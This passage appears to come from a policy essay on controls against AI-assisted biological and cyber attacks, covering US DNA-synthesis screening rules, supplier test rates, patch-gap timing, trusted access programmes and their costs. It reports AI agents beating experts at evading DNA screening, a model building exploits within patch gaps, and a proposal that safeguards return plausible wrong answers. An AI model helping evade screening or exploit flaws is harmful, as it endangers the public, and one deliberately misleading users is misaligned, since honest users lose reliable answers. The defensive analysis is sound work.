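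In the United States, screening was voluntary until recently. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the national policy that the US government issued on 5 November 2026. The policy requires federally funded researchers who work on synthetic DNA to buy it, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for sequences of concern. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by about October 2027.

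The policy's main weakness is that it covers only federally funded researchers, and a lone attacker is unlikely to be one. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Congress could require them to do so, and the legal text already exists, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

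American law also does not apply abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if they need it to sell to American customers, but lists deadlock in Congress among the obstacles.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* about two other gaps. The policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, for which it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins. Researchers can also alter DNA without having it made from scratch. Screening therefore doesn't cover every route.

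How much screening raises an attacker's cost also depends on how many suppliers screen and how well. Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the laboratory trial, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences when testers pose as attackers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those passed such a test, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order and 28% would not.

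Attackers who knew which suppliers were in the 28% would order from them, and screening would barely hinder the attack. Without that knowledge, they would face a 72% chance of being caught on the first order. Sentinel Bio therefore wants published policies and test results to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That makes it harder for the public to judge how well screening works, but a detailed public list of weak suppliers would be worse.

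Suppliers will have to keep improving their checks as AI improves. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading screening. This is one reason refusal training and classifiers should cover requests for help with evasion, as they did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. NIST also has to put the new US policy into practice on a short timetable, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that its funding for this was uncertain.

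Some defences still help after every earlier control has failed. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate one. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British programme that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

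### Faster software updates

The closest equivalent in computer security is patching, but users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time before a published fix reaches them. GLM-5.3 exploited that gap in Epoch's Firefox experiment. Ament and colleagues report that Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week, a fix waits three and a half days on average, and at most seven, before it ships. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build each attack. Weekly updates leave attackers less time, but one who starts as soon as a fix is published could still have several days to use the attack, and longer against users who are slow to install the update.

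Developers can shorten the delay further by keeping a security fix private until they are ready to ship it. Ament and colleagues also advise them to move fixes more quickly from test versions to the main release, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out what a Windows update fixed by examining the finished software, so keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to.

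Some intruders don't have to get past patching. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's September report relied on familiar weaknesses, and a stolen password works just as well on a fully updated machine. Against stolen passwords, the equivalent control is a login that requires more than a password. Faster updates matter most against attackers who use AI to find or exploit flaws, the tasks at which models have improved most.

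### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders gain more from patching if they find the flaws first. Trusted access programmes use the capability lag to give vetted defenders a new model before attackers can get anything as good. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it.

Defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic, through Glasswing, and OpenAI, through Daybreak, let defenders do work that they block for ordinary users, so they can loosen safeguards for people with a good reason to ask without loosening them for everyone.

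Z.ai applied the same idea to an open model when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai says its models found flaws in 269 open-source projects, about nine in each. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan code for the maintainers of such projects, who are often small teams that would struggle to run a large model themselves.

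The number of flaws found doesn't show how many have been fixed, and AI has probably sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. If attackers get a similar model before the flaws are patched, they may rediscover many of them. The value of a head start therefore depends on how much patching people finish during it.

Trusted access could work in biology too. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding a tool will delay attackers less, and the defence will also depend on the coding agents' safeguards.

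### What shared steps cost and where they don't exist

These controls also burden legitimate users. Esvelt expects the new DNA policy to create a lot of work for research institutions' biosafety officers. Weekly updates give organisations less time to check that a new version won't break something they depend on. Trusted access favours large, well-known defenders over small companies and unpaid volunteers, who may protect equally important software but find it harder to prove who they are.

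These burdens seem easier to limit than those of strict safeguards on a general-purpose model. A DNA supplier's customers are buying a particular product and often have an institution behind them, while a chatbot's safeguards have to sort questions from millions of people with every kind of purpose. Sentinel Bio's 2030 targets include cheap, easy access for legitimate customers, so that suppliers can't meet the other targets just by turning people away.

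Zhang and colleagues suggest making model safeguards less obvious to attackers by giving plausible wrong answers. They argue that this may deter an attacker more than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the attacker to look elsewhere. But it carries the same risk for honest users as altering answers to suspected distillers, so it seems suitable only where suspicion is very strong.

Many harms have no unavoidable step that can be guarded in this way. A fraudster needs a victim and a way to collect money, and neither depends on a specialised supplier. Banks can delay a suspicious transfer, but the history of payment cards shows that criminals readily switch to other ways of getting paid. Propaganda needs even less, since anyone can publish it. For these harms, a model's refusal may be one of the few controls an attacker meets, and the attacker can avoid it by downloading a model with its refusals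 removed.

Radiological weapons were the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, but an attacker with a better plan still needs radioactive material. Governments already license and track much of it, and tighter control would hinder an attacker whichever model wrote the plan.
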